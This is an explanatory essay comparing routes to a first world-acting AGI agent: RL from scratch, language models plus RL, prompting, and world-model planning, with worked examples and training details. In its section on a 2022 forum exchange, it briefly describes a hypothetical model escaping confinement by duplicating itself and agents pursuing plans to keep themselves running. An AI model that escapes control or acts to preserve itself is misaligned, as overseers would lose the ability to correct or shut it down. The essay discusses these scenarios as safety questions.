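# Must the first AGI that acts in the real world be trained as an agent, or can it come from a language model?

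## The question, the exchange it comes from and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for a computer system that can do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as a person. An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, choosing its actions for what they bring about. A system can have general ability without being an agent. For example, a program might answer questions on every subject at an expert's level and do nothing else. There are also agents without general ability, such as robot vacuum cleaners. People who think about the future of AI disagree over how the first generally capable agent will be made. Some expect that developers will have to train it to act, by rewarding it for results. Others expect it to come from a language model, a neural network that learns to predict text, either after further training or simply because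 a user asks it to act as an agent. A third group expects it to come from systems that learn a model of the world and plan with it.

### An exchange from December 2022

A short version of the dispute appeared on 3 December 2022, three days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. *Will the first AGI agent have been designed as an agent* (nahoj, 2022) describes a scenario in which the first AI of human ability or better has no goals and is, for instance, a language model like GPT. Then somebody, possibly a random user, makes a chatbot out of one copy and tells it to behave as a goal-oriented AI. The bot now behaves as an agent, and it can reach the outside world through the person talking to it. nahoj asked whether this was plausible, and whether it changed anything for safety compared with an AGI that had goals from the start.

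The forum member who gave the main answer set aside the label "AGI" because language models already met the minimum standard for it. The test they used instead was whether a program could get around in the real world nearly as well as a person and succeed at plans to keep itself running. They expected that such a program would have to work "out of the box" rather than be a "pure simulacrum". On the forum, a simulacrum is anything a language model portrays in text. A prompt can produce a forest or a travel agent, and when the character has aims and acts on them, the model is simulating an agent. The answerer added that language models might well be involved, but that training one by reinforcement learning to be an agent would count as "designing it as an agent".

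nahoj pressed the point. Suppose the model had human-level ability lying unused, and emulated an agent just long enough to get out of the box, for example by duplicating itself. (The phrase had changed its meaning between the two posts. The answerer meant a program that works as delivered, nahoj an AI that escapes confinement.) Could that not happen? The answerer did not rule it out. Scenarios of this sort would need "extremely souped-up models of the world" relative to those of the day, and it seemed reasonable to concentrate on deliberate attempts to build an AGI that navigates the real world. When nahoj asked why the other cases deserved less attention, the answerer's reason was that they were less likely.

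The last part of the thread concerns question-answering systems. There, nahoj observed that OpenAI's most advanced AIs were not agents, and asked why we shouldn't keep building stronger question-answerers until they are smarter than people, then ask them how to make AI safe. The answerer granted that one could reach superintelligence that way, "except that before that happens" someone else would make an AI that actively seeks out information and navigates the world. The answerer also doubted that the plan was safe. People can trust large sequence models because they use them on problems for which they can supply many examples of humans succeeding. Nobody has such examples for aligning a superhuman AI with human interests, so by default the system would give the sort of bad answer a human would give, and trying to avoid that default carries its own risks. The answerer did not object to building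 tools that help human researchers.

### Possible, first, designed

The exchange mixes a claim about what is possible with a forecast about what will come first. nahoj raised the possibility that a language model without goals could, on instruction, act as an agent well enough to pass the test. The answerer never denied this, and one working case would establish it. They disagree about the forecast. The answerer expects that the first program to pass will be one that somebody set out to make an agent. That depends at least as much on what developers choose to build as on what prompting can do, and agents are worth more to developers than tools. The thread contains no technical argument that a prompted model would fail, only an estimate of how far the models of 2022 were from succeeding, which has little bearing on the models of 2026.

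The proviso about reinforcement learning concerns whether a language model that later learns from reward was "designed as an agent". That is a choice about how to use the term, so no experiment can overturn it, but the proviso does make the forecast less bold. It lets the forecast come true if the first such program is a language model with reward training on top, which many people would describe as an agent that came from a language model. The same event would count against the forecast without the proviso.

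The answerer also wrote "expect", not "must". The sentence does include "have to", but only as part of what the answerer expects. The stronger thesis, that the first AGI able to act in the world must be trained as an agent, would need an argument that no amount of prompting could be enough. Nobody in the thread offers that argument, and it would be unfair to attribute the stronger thesis to the answerer.

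There is good reason to prefer the test to the label "AGI", because an observer can check navigation and persistence, whereas it is hard to say when a system becomes AGI. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a 2024 interview that he no longer thinks of AGI as a moment in time. It also describes a 2023 proposal from Google DeepMind researchers to replace the question of whether a system is AGI with how capable it is and over what range. They grade systems on six levels, from no AI to superhuman, and separately as narrow or general. A commenter in the forum thread *AGI is Here* compared the term to the question of which way your house lies, which has a plain answer from across the city but none once you are inside. The commenter had felt inside the house since GPT-2, a language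 model from 2019. Navigation and persistence are separate abilities, since a program might run errands all over the internet and never make a plan to keep itself going. The test concerns whether such plans succeed, regardless of whether the program came up with them or a user asked for them.

### The terms, with a train to book

One job will serve to explain the vocabulary: book a train from Vienna to Venice next Friday for under 100 euros.

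A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, on a very large body of recorded text, and the result is called a base model. That text includes timetables, travel diaries and booking confirmations, so if a user types in the request about Venice, a base model may well continue with a convincing confirmation number even though nobody has bought a ticket.

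The model can buy the ticket only if something connects its output to a booking site. A scaffold does this. It is an ordinary program that gives the model the current web page, carries out the action the model names, and calls the model again with the resulting page. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes a common form of this cycle. The model receives a goal and an observation, writes out its reasoning, and then produces an action. The environment returns the next observation, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends and a reward arrives. In nahoj's scenario no scaffold is needed, because the human user can carry out the same steps by hand.

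The model receives only the page, while the number of seats left and whether the fare will go up in a minute stay hidden on the railway's computers. Researchers therefore describe such tasks as partially observable Markov decision processes, which have a hidden state of the world, a rule for how actions change it, and observations that reveal only part of it. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives a shopping example similar to the train one. The observation is the current web page and the instruction, the action is text such as "click[buy now]", and the environment returns the next page, a reward and a signal for whether the episode is over.

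A policy is the rule that turns what an agent has observed into an action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a language model's probabilities over the next token already form a policy. The model needs no extra part, and training only has to adjust its weights, the numbers inside the network. But any rule for choosing outputs is a policy in this formal sense, even a very bad one, so having a policy does not make a system an agent in the sense of choosing actions for their effects.

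There are two main ways to improve a policy. In imitation learning, the network learns to reproduce the recorded clicks of people booking trains. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system tries to book trains itself, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned it. The reward may combine several criteria. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a weighted sum, given at the end of the run. Its main component checks that the task is complete, and others score things like style or the use of particular tools. For the train, the main check would be that a ticket exists with the right date and price. According to the same paper, an agent of this kind usually starts as a pretrained language model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, a round of imitation learning that adapts it to calling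 tools.

Not all reinforcement learning of language models teaches them to act in this way. When nahoj wrote, ChatGPT had already been through RL with a reward based on which answers people preferred. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats such preference training as a degenerate decision process with a single step, in which the model answers a prompt and the episode ends. It describes agentic RL as running over many steps in an environment that changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* instead counts every token as an action, so even a single answer has hundreds of steps. Under either count, the important difference is that a model writing an answer gets nothing back except its own words, whereas a booking site can return a page showing that the train is full.

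### What the two kinds of training maximise

Pretraining maximises the log-likelihood of recorded text:

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ is the model's weights. Suppose a diary in the training data contains the words "we took the night train to Venice". If the model gives "Venice" a probability of 0.2, that token adds log 0.2, or about −1.6, to the sum. If the probability rises to 0.5, the token adds about −0.7. The model's outputs don't change the diary. A written account of a journey that went wrong also counts as much as an account of one that went right.

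Reinforcement learning maximises expected total reward:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\pi}[R(\tau)]$$

A trajectory $\tau$ is the full record of one run, $p_\pi$ gives the probability of each possible run when policy $\pi$ chooses the actions, and $R(\tau)$ is the run's total reward, often with later rewards discounted. If the right ticket earns 1 and anything else earns 0, then without discounting $J$ is the probability that a run ends with the right ticket.

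*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two ways to raise $J$. One is indirect: learn a value function, an estimate of how much reward lies ahead, and choose actions by it. The other changes the policy directly, along what researchers call the policy gradient. In its simplest form, with $h_t$ for everything the system has observed and done up to step $t$, this is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big]$$

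The formula uses the same log-probability as pretraining, now applied to actions $a_t$, but the policy generates the runs itself and each run is weighted in proportion to its reward. If the runs came from a clerk's records instead, and all had equal weight, the formula would describe imitation learning. Imitation and learning from reward are therefore mathematically closer than the debate might suggest, though the practical consequences of the difference are large. Learning from reward gives a system an incentive to use a more efficient route that no clerk ever took, as long as it sometimes finds that route by chance, while imitation gives it no such incentive.

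That last condition is a serious one. Suppose a booking takes 30 steps, each with ten options of which one is right, and the reward comes only at the end. A network that picks at random will succeed about once in $10^{30}$ runs, so in practice it will never earn a reward and will have nothing to learn from. A pretrained policy that gets each step right nine times in ten will finish about 4 runs in 100, and RL can build on those. These numbers are invented, and designers can make the task easier by also rewarding partial progress. Still, the example helps explain why Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* calls RL "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" but the least bad way to learn to control something complex.

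When RL starts from a language model, developers usually also keep the policy close to a reference policy, commonly the model as it was before RL. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* explains that without this constraint, training can drift into degenerate solutions, such as text that scores well but is useless.

A world model instead learns to predict what will happen next given an action, such as which page will follow a click on the cheapest fare. It doesn't choose actions itself, so a planner has to try out sequences of actions in the model and pick the one with the best predicted result, and somebody has to specify what "best" means. These ingredients can be combined in four ways to build a program that could pass the answerer's test.

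| Route | What training optimises | How the system comes to choose actions | Booking the train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from the start | Expected total reward, beginning from random weights | Reward shapes the whole policy | The system clicks at random on practice sites until some purchases earn reward, then repeats what worked |
| Language model, then RL | Log-likelihood of recorded data, then expected total reward | Pretraining supplies a first policy and reward alters it | The system starts out with a fair idea of how bookings go, and practice makes it reliable |
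| Language model prompted to act | Log-likelihood of recorded data | A prompt describes an agent, and a scaffold or a person carries out the actions that the model names | A user tells the model to be a travel agent, and the scaffold does the clicking |
| Learned world model plus planning | Accuracy in predicting what follows an action | A planner compares predicted outcomes and takes the best sequence | The system predicts where each click would lead and searches for a path that ends with the right ticket |

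## The case for training an agent by reward from the start

Richard Sutton, David Silver and Khurram Javed are the best-known advocates of building agents that learn from their own experience rather than from text. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for helping to found modern reinforcement learning. Silver and Javed were his students, and Silver later led the work on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Sutton takes his definition of intelligence from the computer scientist John McCarthy, who called it the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. By that definition, a program without a goal isn't intelligent, even if it writes well, and the natural way to build an intelligent program is to give it a goal from the start and let it learn from experience how to achieve it.

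### An agent with four parts

Sutton described his design to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview. The agent lives in a continuous stream of sensations, actions and rewards. Everything it knows is about that stream, such as what tends to follow a given action, so it can check its knowledge against what happens next. The design has four parts. The policy picks the action. The value function measures how well things are going by predicting the reward still to come. Perception turns raw input into a sense of the current situation. The fourth part is the world model, which Sutton calls the transition model. In the train example, perception would work out from the page that the agent has chosen a fare but not yet paid. The transition model would predict that clicking "continue" brings up the payment form, the value function would put the chance of success at, say,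 80%, and the policy would click the button.

Patel wondered whether reward carries enough information to teach an agent everything a new employee learns on the job. Sutton answered that most of the learning doesn't come from reward. The agent learns its transition model from every sensation, by comparing what it expected with what it got. "Training by reward" is therefore a slightly misleading name for his position, because reward defines what counts as good, but the agent learns much of the rest through prediction.

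The value function learns by temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Sutton invented. After each step the agent moves its old estimate towards a better-informed one:

$$V(s_t)\leftarrow V(s_t)+\alpha\,\big[\,r_{t+1}+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\,\big]$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the estimated value of the situation at step $t$, $r_{t+1}$ is the reward just received, $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, and $\alpha$ is the step size, which sets how much the estimate changes. The quantity in brackets is the TD error, which is positive when things turn out better than the agent expected.

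Suppose again that only the right ticket earns a reward, of 1, and let $\gamma=1$, so that a value is the estimated chance of success. The agent is on the results page, which it values at 0.5. It clicks a 79-euro fare and reaches a page with free seats, which it values at 0.8. No reward has arrived yet, so the error is 0 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. With $\alpha=0.1$ the value of the results page rises to 0.53, and the positive error also makes the policy more likely to choose that click again. Then someone else takes the last seat and the run ends without a reward. The error is now 0 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.8, and the value of the seat page drops to 0.72. On the next attempt the agent will move its estimate for the results page towards 0.72 instead of 0.8, so the effect of the failure spreads to earlier pages one page at a time.

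The simplest policy gradient credits every action in a run according to the run's total reward. With TD learning, the agent can credit a step as soon as its estimate of future reward rises. Sutton's example is chess, where taking an opponent's piece raises the player's estimated chance of winning, and that rise immediately reinforces the move that led to it. He applied the same reasoning to Patel's example of a startup founder who may wait ten years for the payoff. However, the method still needs a first success, because values that start at zero stay there until some reward arrives.

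### Whether text can supply a starting point

Many researchers would accept all four parts and still begin with a language model, because they think pretraining gives the agent a prior, meaning a sensible first idea of what to do. Sutton told Patel that text can't supply one. He argued that a prior is an initial belief about the truth, so there must be a truth for it to be about. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward. Nothing in a language model's training defines the right thing to say, and the model learns only what a person said in that position. Sutton also doesn't count next-token prediction as a goal, because predicting tokens doesn't affect which tokens arrive. He adds that the network copies people who have models of the world, but that a model of what they say is not itself a model of the world.

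Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), grants that pretraining teaches a network what a human was likely to say. He thinks the useful question is whether this helps the network learn from ground truth afterwards. With RL, developers have taught pretrained models to perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and to write working applications, and he thinks nobody could have done either starting from random weights. On this view, the RL reward is the standard that Sutton found missing, and training can use it to check what the model learned in pretraining.

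The train example suggests that Patel is right about this. Suppose a pretrained model assigns a probability of 0.9 to clicking the cheapest fare because clerks usually clicked it. During pretraining, that figure only describes what clerks do. Once a developer adds a reward for buying the right ticket, it also serves as an initial guess that the click leads to reward, and a few hundred runs will show whether the guess is good. The policy-gradient formula works with any starting weights. Sutton conceded most of this when he said that, given a reward, people can provide prior knowledge and the agent can then check it. His argument shows that a base model on its own has no standard of success, but it doesn't rule out that a system with such a standard could use what the base model contains.

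A weaker version of the argument still holds. The model's prior determines which actions the agent tries, and RL can reinforce only those. If every clerk in the training data booked through the national railway, the model may give almost no probability to using a cheaper foreign site, and the agent may never try it during training. The problem in that case is a bad prior, and how often that happens is an empirical question.

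Patel's case also has weaknesses. He describes imitation as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, but in pretraining the predicted token doesn't affect what comes next, which was Sutton's complaint. Patel's case doesn't depend on that comparison, though. His examples also come from fields where a computer can easily check an answer. Sutton replied to the mathematics example that working out the consequences of assumptions differs from learning how the physical world behaves. That is fair, but an agent that started from random weights would face the same shortage of clear rewards.

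When Patel kept asking why one couldn't begin with a language model, Sutton switched to an argument from history that he had been making for years. He said there was "never any reason why that has to be bad", but that in practice it had always turned out badly.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, found a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into their programs, which helps at first and is satisfying to them. Then progress levels off, and a rival method eventually wins by using far more computation for search or learning. The underlying cause is the falling price of computation, which favours methods that can use more of it. In chess, a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode a human understanding of the game. In speech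 recognition, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

Language models don't clearly belong on either side of this history. They learn, and they use enormous amounts of computation, but they learn from human knowledge. In the 2026 Sequoia Capital interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called them both a positive and a negative example, because they made a great deal of scaling possible but the finite supply of text will eventually hold them back.

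Most of the essay's own cases can't show whether learning from human examples is itself a handicap, because the losing systems relied on knowledge that people had written in by hand. The winning speech recognisers had learned from recordings of people talking. Showing a handicap would require a case in which much the same learning method did better without human examples. The game of Go comes close to providing one.

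### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 used a network that first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved by reinforcement learning. A search procedure used this network to look ahead. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random weights and the rules of Go (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017). It played against itself, running 1,600 simulations guided by its network in each position. This search usually found stronger moves than the network alone, so training adjusted the network to match the search's choices. Training also taught the network to predict the winner. The improved network then made the next search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

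That score overstates what the program gained by dropping human data, because the program also had a better network. Silver and colleagues measured two changes of architecture and found that each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. AlphaGo Master is a fairer opponent because it used the new algorithm and architecture but kept human data and some hand-made features. A larger AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11 after 40 days of training. Zero was rated 5,185, Master 4,858, and the version that beat Lee 3,739, so the gap between Master and Zero is less than a quarter of the improvement from the Lee version to Zero. Master had also already beaten top professionals 60–0. Starting from human data may have made it weaker, but didn't keep it from superhuman play. Patel makes the same point about the original AlphaGo.

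Imitation alone did far worse. A network of the new design that learned only to predict expert moves played better at first, and it stayed better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training.

DeepMind then applied the method to chess and shogi, again with only the rules, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). The resulting program, AlphaZero, used a general method, but as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. When Patel raised this, Sutton said the designers had never set out to make one agent for all the games. That is a reasonable defence of the designers, but it leaves open whether a single agent would have worked.

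Go is also unusually well suited to learning from scratch. When a random player faces a copy of itself, one of the two must win, so there is reward from the first game, and the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner. Using a railway's website doesn't guarantee early reward, and its difficulty doesn't adjust to the learner.

### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) accept that earlier agents trained by reward succeeded only in simulators and never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones. They write that the field turned to human data for its breadth, but in their view it lost an agent's ability to discover knowledge for itself. They predict a new period in which data from agents' own experience will far exceed human data.

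The agents they describe differ from chatbots in four ways. The agents learn from a stream of experience that lasts for months or years, whereas a chatbot carries little from one conversation to the next. They act and observe through more than dialogue, and might operate a computer, a telescope or a robotic arm. Their rewards come from the measured consequences of their actions. And they use a world model to help them reason about experience, in ways that need not resemble human thought.

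Of these, the change in rewards departs furthest from training chatbots on human ratings. If an expert judges cake recipes only by reading them, the agent can't discover a recipe better than the expert can recognise, but it can if somebody eats the cake and reports how it tasted. Silver and Sutton call this second kind of reward grounded. To keep agents under a user's direction, they suggest a second network that turns the user's goal into a reward. For example, "Improve my fitness" might become a function of heart rate, sleep and steps taken, which would then be corrected according to how satisfied the user was.

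They also give a historical argument for grounding. An agent trained only on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved past each view by making hypotheses and testing them. This is a good argument for letting an agent run experiments, but it gives no reason to keep the agent from learning from human writing first, since Newton himself had read his predecessors.

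Silver and Sutton argue that most of an agent's learning will come from its own experience, a claim that is compatible with pretraining. Their leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, and its RL algorithm then generated 100 million more. Silver and Sutton also allow that an agent might use a language model's computations to choose its actions while planning.

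### Opposed in practice, not in principle

Sutton told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that there is no reason in principle for prior knowledge and learning to be opposed, but that in practice they have been enemies, because people attached to existing knowledge want it to win and so play down learning. *The Bitter Lesson* had already said in its first paragraph that the two need not conflict but tend to, since time spent on one is time not spent on the other.

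Javed went further in the same interview, saying, "We can do as much pre-training as we want." He objects to keeping the weights fixed once people start using the model, because the world is too big for anyone to teach it all in advance. He doesn't think developers could fix an existing model just by continuing to train it with his and Sutton's algorithms, because those algorithms have to learn how to learn from the beginning. But he was open to the idea of a new foundation model (a large pretrained network) trained with them.

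These statements leave little support for the claim that the first such AGI must be trained as an agent from the start. If prior knowledge does no harm in principle, a capable agent could be developed from a language model. The remaining objection is a forecast that researchers will rely too heavily on human data and neglect learning from experience. That may be right, but it doesn't obviously describe a laboratory that puts a large share of its effort into reward training after pretraining. Sutton also expects people to copy a trained robot and let the copy keep learning, instead of training each robot from scratch, so even on his view most agents would begin with a great deal of prior knowledge.

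### An argument for pretraining by reward

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) give a more technical version of the bad-prior problem in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*. They suspect that next-token prediction leaves a model in a local minimum, a solution that small changes can't improve even though a much better one exists elsewhere. For example, a network trained on "5+3=8; 2+1=3" can lower its prediction error by learning which symbols usually follow which, without learning to add. Reward training that starts from such a solution may never find the better one.

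Han and colleagues' first evidence comes from obscure programming languages. Brainfuck has eight commands and works on a strip of memory cells, while a Befunge program can run in any direction across a two-dimensional grid. They gave six models the rules, some worked examples and tasks that are easy in Python. In Brainfuck, with ten examples, GPT-4o printed two-letter words correctly 13% of the time and failed every attempt to copy or sort a short input. OpenAI's o1, which had been trained extensively with RL for reasoning, scored 65% on printing and 95% on copying, but only 1% on sorting five items. It had no such lead in Befunge, where it printed slightly less reliably than GPT-4o (93% against 100%) and neither model solved any of the Fibonacci or factorial problems.

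Since o1 is itself a pretrained language model, its result in Brainfuck supports adding RL to pretraining, but isn't evidence for replacing pretraining with RL. Han and colleagues tested replacement in Go, on a small 9×9 board. An agent trained by reward from scratch won every game against one that imitated the top 100 players. It also won 66% of games against an agent trained first by imitation and then by reward, with a penalty for straying from the imitated policy. When that penalty was five times as strong, the from-scratch agent won 92%. The handicap evidently grew with the penalty, and Han and colleagues accept that without one, and with unlimited training, both kinds of agent could reach the same optimal policy. They reply that RL on language models generally needs the penalty to keep the text from degenerating.

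A third experiment tested a small pretrained model, Qwen 1.5B, on questions about perpendicular vectors. Reward training alone raised its test score from 89% to 93%. When the researchers first fine-tuned it on questions with bare answers and then applied reward, the score fell to 80%, apparently because the model had learned to answer without working through the steps. This is a reason for caution about imitating bare answers, but every version again started from pretraining.

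Han and colleagues propose using RL to train a network on artificial tasks with a small vocabulary, so that it learns to reason, and then transferring that skill to language. They call training on ordinary language by reward alone infeasible, because there are about 40,000 possible tokens at each step. They list the choice of tasks and the method of transfer as open questions.

By 2026, models' results in obscure programming languages depended heavily on how they were allowed to work. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) set 80 problems in five such languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python, but no model got above about 11% in any of the obscure languages, even with five rounds of feedback from the interpreter, the program that runs the code. Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra,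 2026) gave models the same problems in four of the languages, along with a workspace where they could edit files and run code as often as they liked. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 98.8% in Brainfuck and 100% in the other three. It solved the Brainfuck problems largely by writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code.

| How GPT-5.4 worked | Brainfuck problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, from the language's documentation | 2.5% |
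| Up to five rounds of interpreter feedback | 6.2% |
| A workspace with unlimited test runs, but no generator programs | 36% |
| The same workspace, with generator programs allowed | 98.8% |

A defender of Han and colleagues could object that going through Python is exactly the reliance on familiar patterns that they complained about. The objection has some merit, and weaker agents gained little from the same workspace. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, solved 5% of the problems in Brainfuck. But the stronger models used Python without being told to, and a programmer who did the same would be considered ingenious. Even when it wrote the language directly, GPT-5.4 solved more than a third of the problems. Models that start from text can therefore do better than the low scores of 2025. Only a large-scale attempt could show whether reward-based pretraining would do better still.

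### The brain as a precedent

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, similarly expects language models to stall short of AGI and a brain-like system to get there. He bases this view on neuroscience. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series he wrote, divides the brain into two systems. The larger, which includes the cortex, starts out knowing almost nothing and learns during a person's life. The smaller, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate and supplies the rewards, such as relief from hunger or the pleasure of company. Byrnes regards the combination as a form of reinforcement learning with a learned world model and a value function, which is close to Sutton's four parts.

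The brain proves that such a design can work, since humans invented language and science without a more advanced species to imitate. It is much weaker evidence about what engineers will build first, because the innate part of the brain took a very long time to evolve and nobody knows how to write down the rewards that evolved with it.

People also learn a great deal from one another, though how much this matters is disputed. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but called it a small thing on top of trial and error, and said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. His better argument is that a teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but not which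 muscles to move to say it. Javed added, speaking to Sequoia Capital, that copying another person's exact movements would produce a different sound because the two bodies differ. This seriously limits what text can teach an agent that has to move around in a physical body, but it matters less for an agent that books train tickets.

### Two companies

Silver and Sutton have each started a company to pursue these ideas. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence in London, aims to build superintelligence by reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. Three of the new cofounders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. Kahn mentions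 no research results, and the company declined to comment beyond confirming the hires.

Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026. Their goal, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026), is an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. The agent is based on a design Sutton presented the year before. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) summarises the design as model-based RL in which every component learns continually, each weight has its own learned step size, and the agent keeps forming new abstractions. The founders have published work on parts of this, including a method that keeps adding new random units to a network so that it doesn't lose its ability to learn. But they described the complete agent to Sequoia Capital as a plan and reported no results from the company. Sutton says researchers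 still can't build agents that learn a model of the world and then plan with it, with perhaps an occasional exception.

Which kind of agent comes first depends partly on how quickly training by reward advances. Sutton hopes for much better continual learning within a couple of years, and Javed thinks a trillion-parameter system running on 20 watts could be possible in five to ten years. Javed also expects performance to get worse before it gets better, and says this is why large laboratories with products to sell won't take this approach. Patel thinks that if language models reach AGI first, the systems they then build will almost certainly follow Sutton's design.

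## The case for starting from a language model and training it to act

Most people who build agents for computer work in 2026 start from a pretrained language model rather than random weights. They train it to imitate worked examples, then reward it for completing tasks. They start from a language model mainly because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a system already does some of the time, and a language model does the right thing often enough for rewards to start improving it.

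### A training sequence from 2026

The largest laboratories publish little about how they train their agents, so the details have to come from open projects. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete training sequence used by a team at Amazon. The team began with GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public base model with 106 billion parameters, and put it through eight more stages.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on about 9 million examples from 17 public datasets. Other language models had written many of the examples. Nearly half of the examples showed agents at work, including the request, the reasoning, the tool call and the tool's reply. Only the assistant's tokens counted towards the training loss, so the model learned to write tool calls but not the tools' replies. Chang and colleagues say this stage gives sparse rewards "enough initial successes to reinforce".

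Seven stages of RL followed. The first three used single problems in mathematics and science, programming, and following instructions, and the last used a learned model of human preferences. The three in between trained the model to act:

| Stage | What the agent does | What decides the reward | Training tasks | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General agent | Calls tools that read and change a database | A program checks the final state of the database | About 2,000 | 74.0 → 83.8 on Tau2-Retail (customer service) |
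| Coding agent | Runs shell commands on an isolated computer | Software tests, run at the end | About 4,000 | 38.8 → 40.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) |
| Search agent | Searches the web, reads pages, runs Python | A language model compares the answer with a reference | About 2,200 | 34.2 → 37.2 on BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find) |

In one task from the first of these stages, the agent has to make a playlist of an artist's most popular tracks. It calls tools on a simulated music service, and when it stops, a program inspects the database and gives a reward of 1 or 0. A developer could train an agent to book rail tickets in the same way, on a mock railway site.

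The gain from the coding stage was small. The model already solved 65.6% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, before that stage began, and the finished model scored the same. Chang and colleagues had stopped the stage when they ran out of computing time, so its result says little about what longer training would do. (Whether RL adds new abilities at all is disputed.)

The method also needs tasks with checkable results. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, point out that many websites provide no check. For example, a form may appear to go through without showing whether each field was right. They say that most language agents therefore still learn by imitating experts. Their method has the agent try alternatives to the expert's action and learn to predict the resulting page, which requires no reward. This partly answers Sutton's complaint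 that language models don't predict what the world will do. Where rewards were available, agents first trained this way also did better in later RL than agents that had only imitated experts.

### Learning from a group of attempts

All three agent stages at Amazon used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of the policy gradient. Sutton's agent judges each step with a value function. GRPO has no value function. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares the attempts with one another. If $G$ attempts earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, with mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

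$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Training then adjusts the weights to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

Here $L_i$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in attempt $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio outside a narrow band, so one lucky group can't change the policy much.

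Suppose the model tries to book the Venice train eight times and gets the right ticket twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.463. Each success has an advantage of 0.75/0.463, or about 1.62, and each failure has one of −0.25/0.463, or about −0.54. Every token in the two successful attempts becomes more likely and every token in the six failures becomes less likely, including those for any sensible clicks. Over many groups of attempts, these errors mostly cancel out, because sensible clicks occur more often in successful attempts.

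If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the group. Before the search stage, Chang and colleagues' model failed all eight attempts on 15.5% of the candidate questions and passed all eight on 31.4%. They kept only the questions it solved one to three times.

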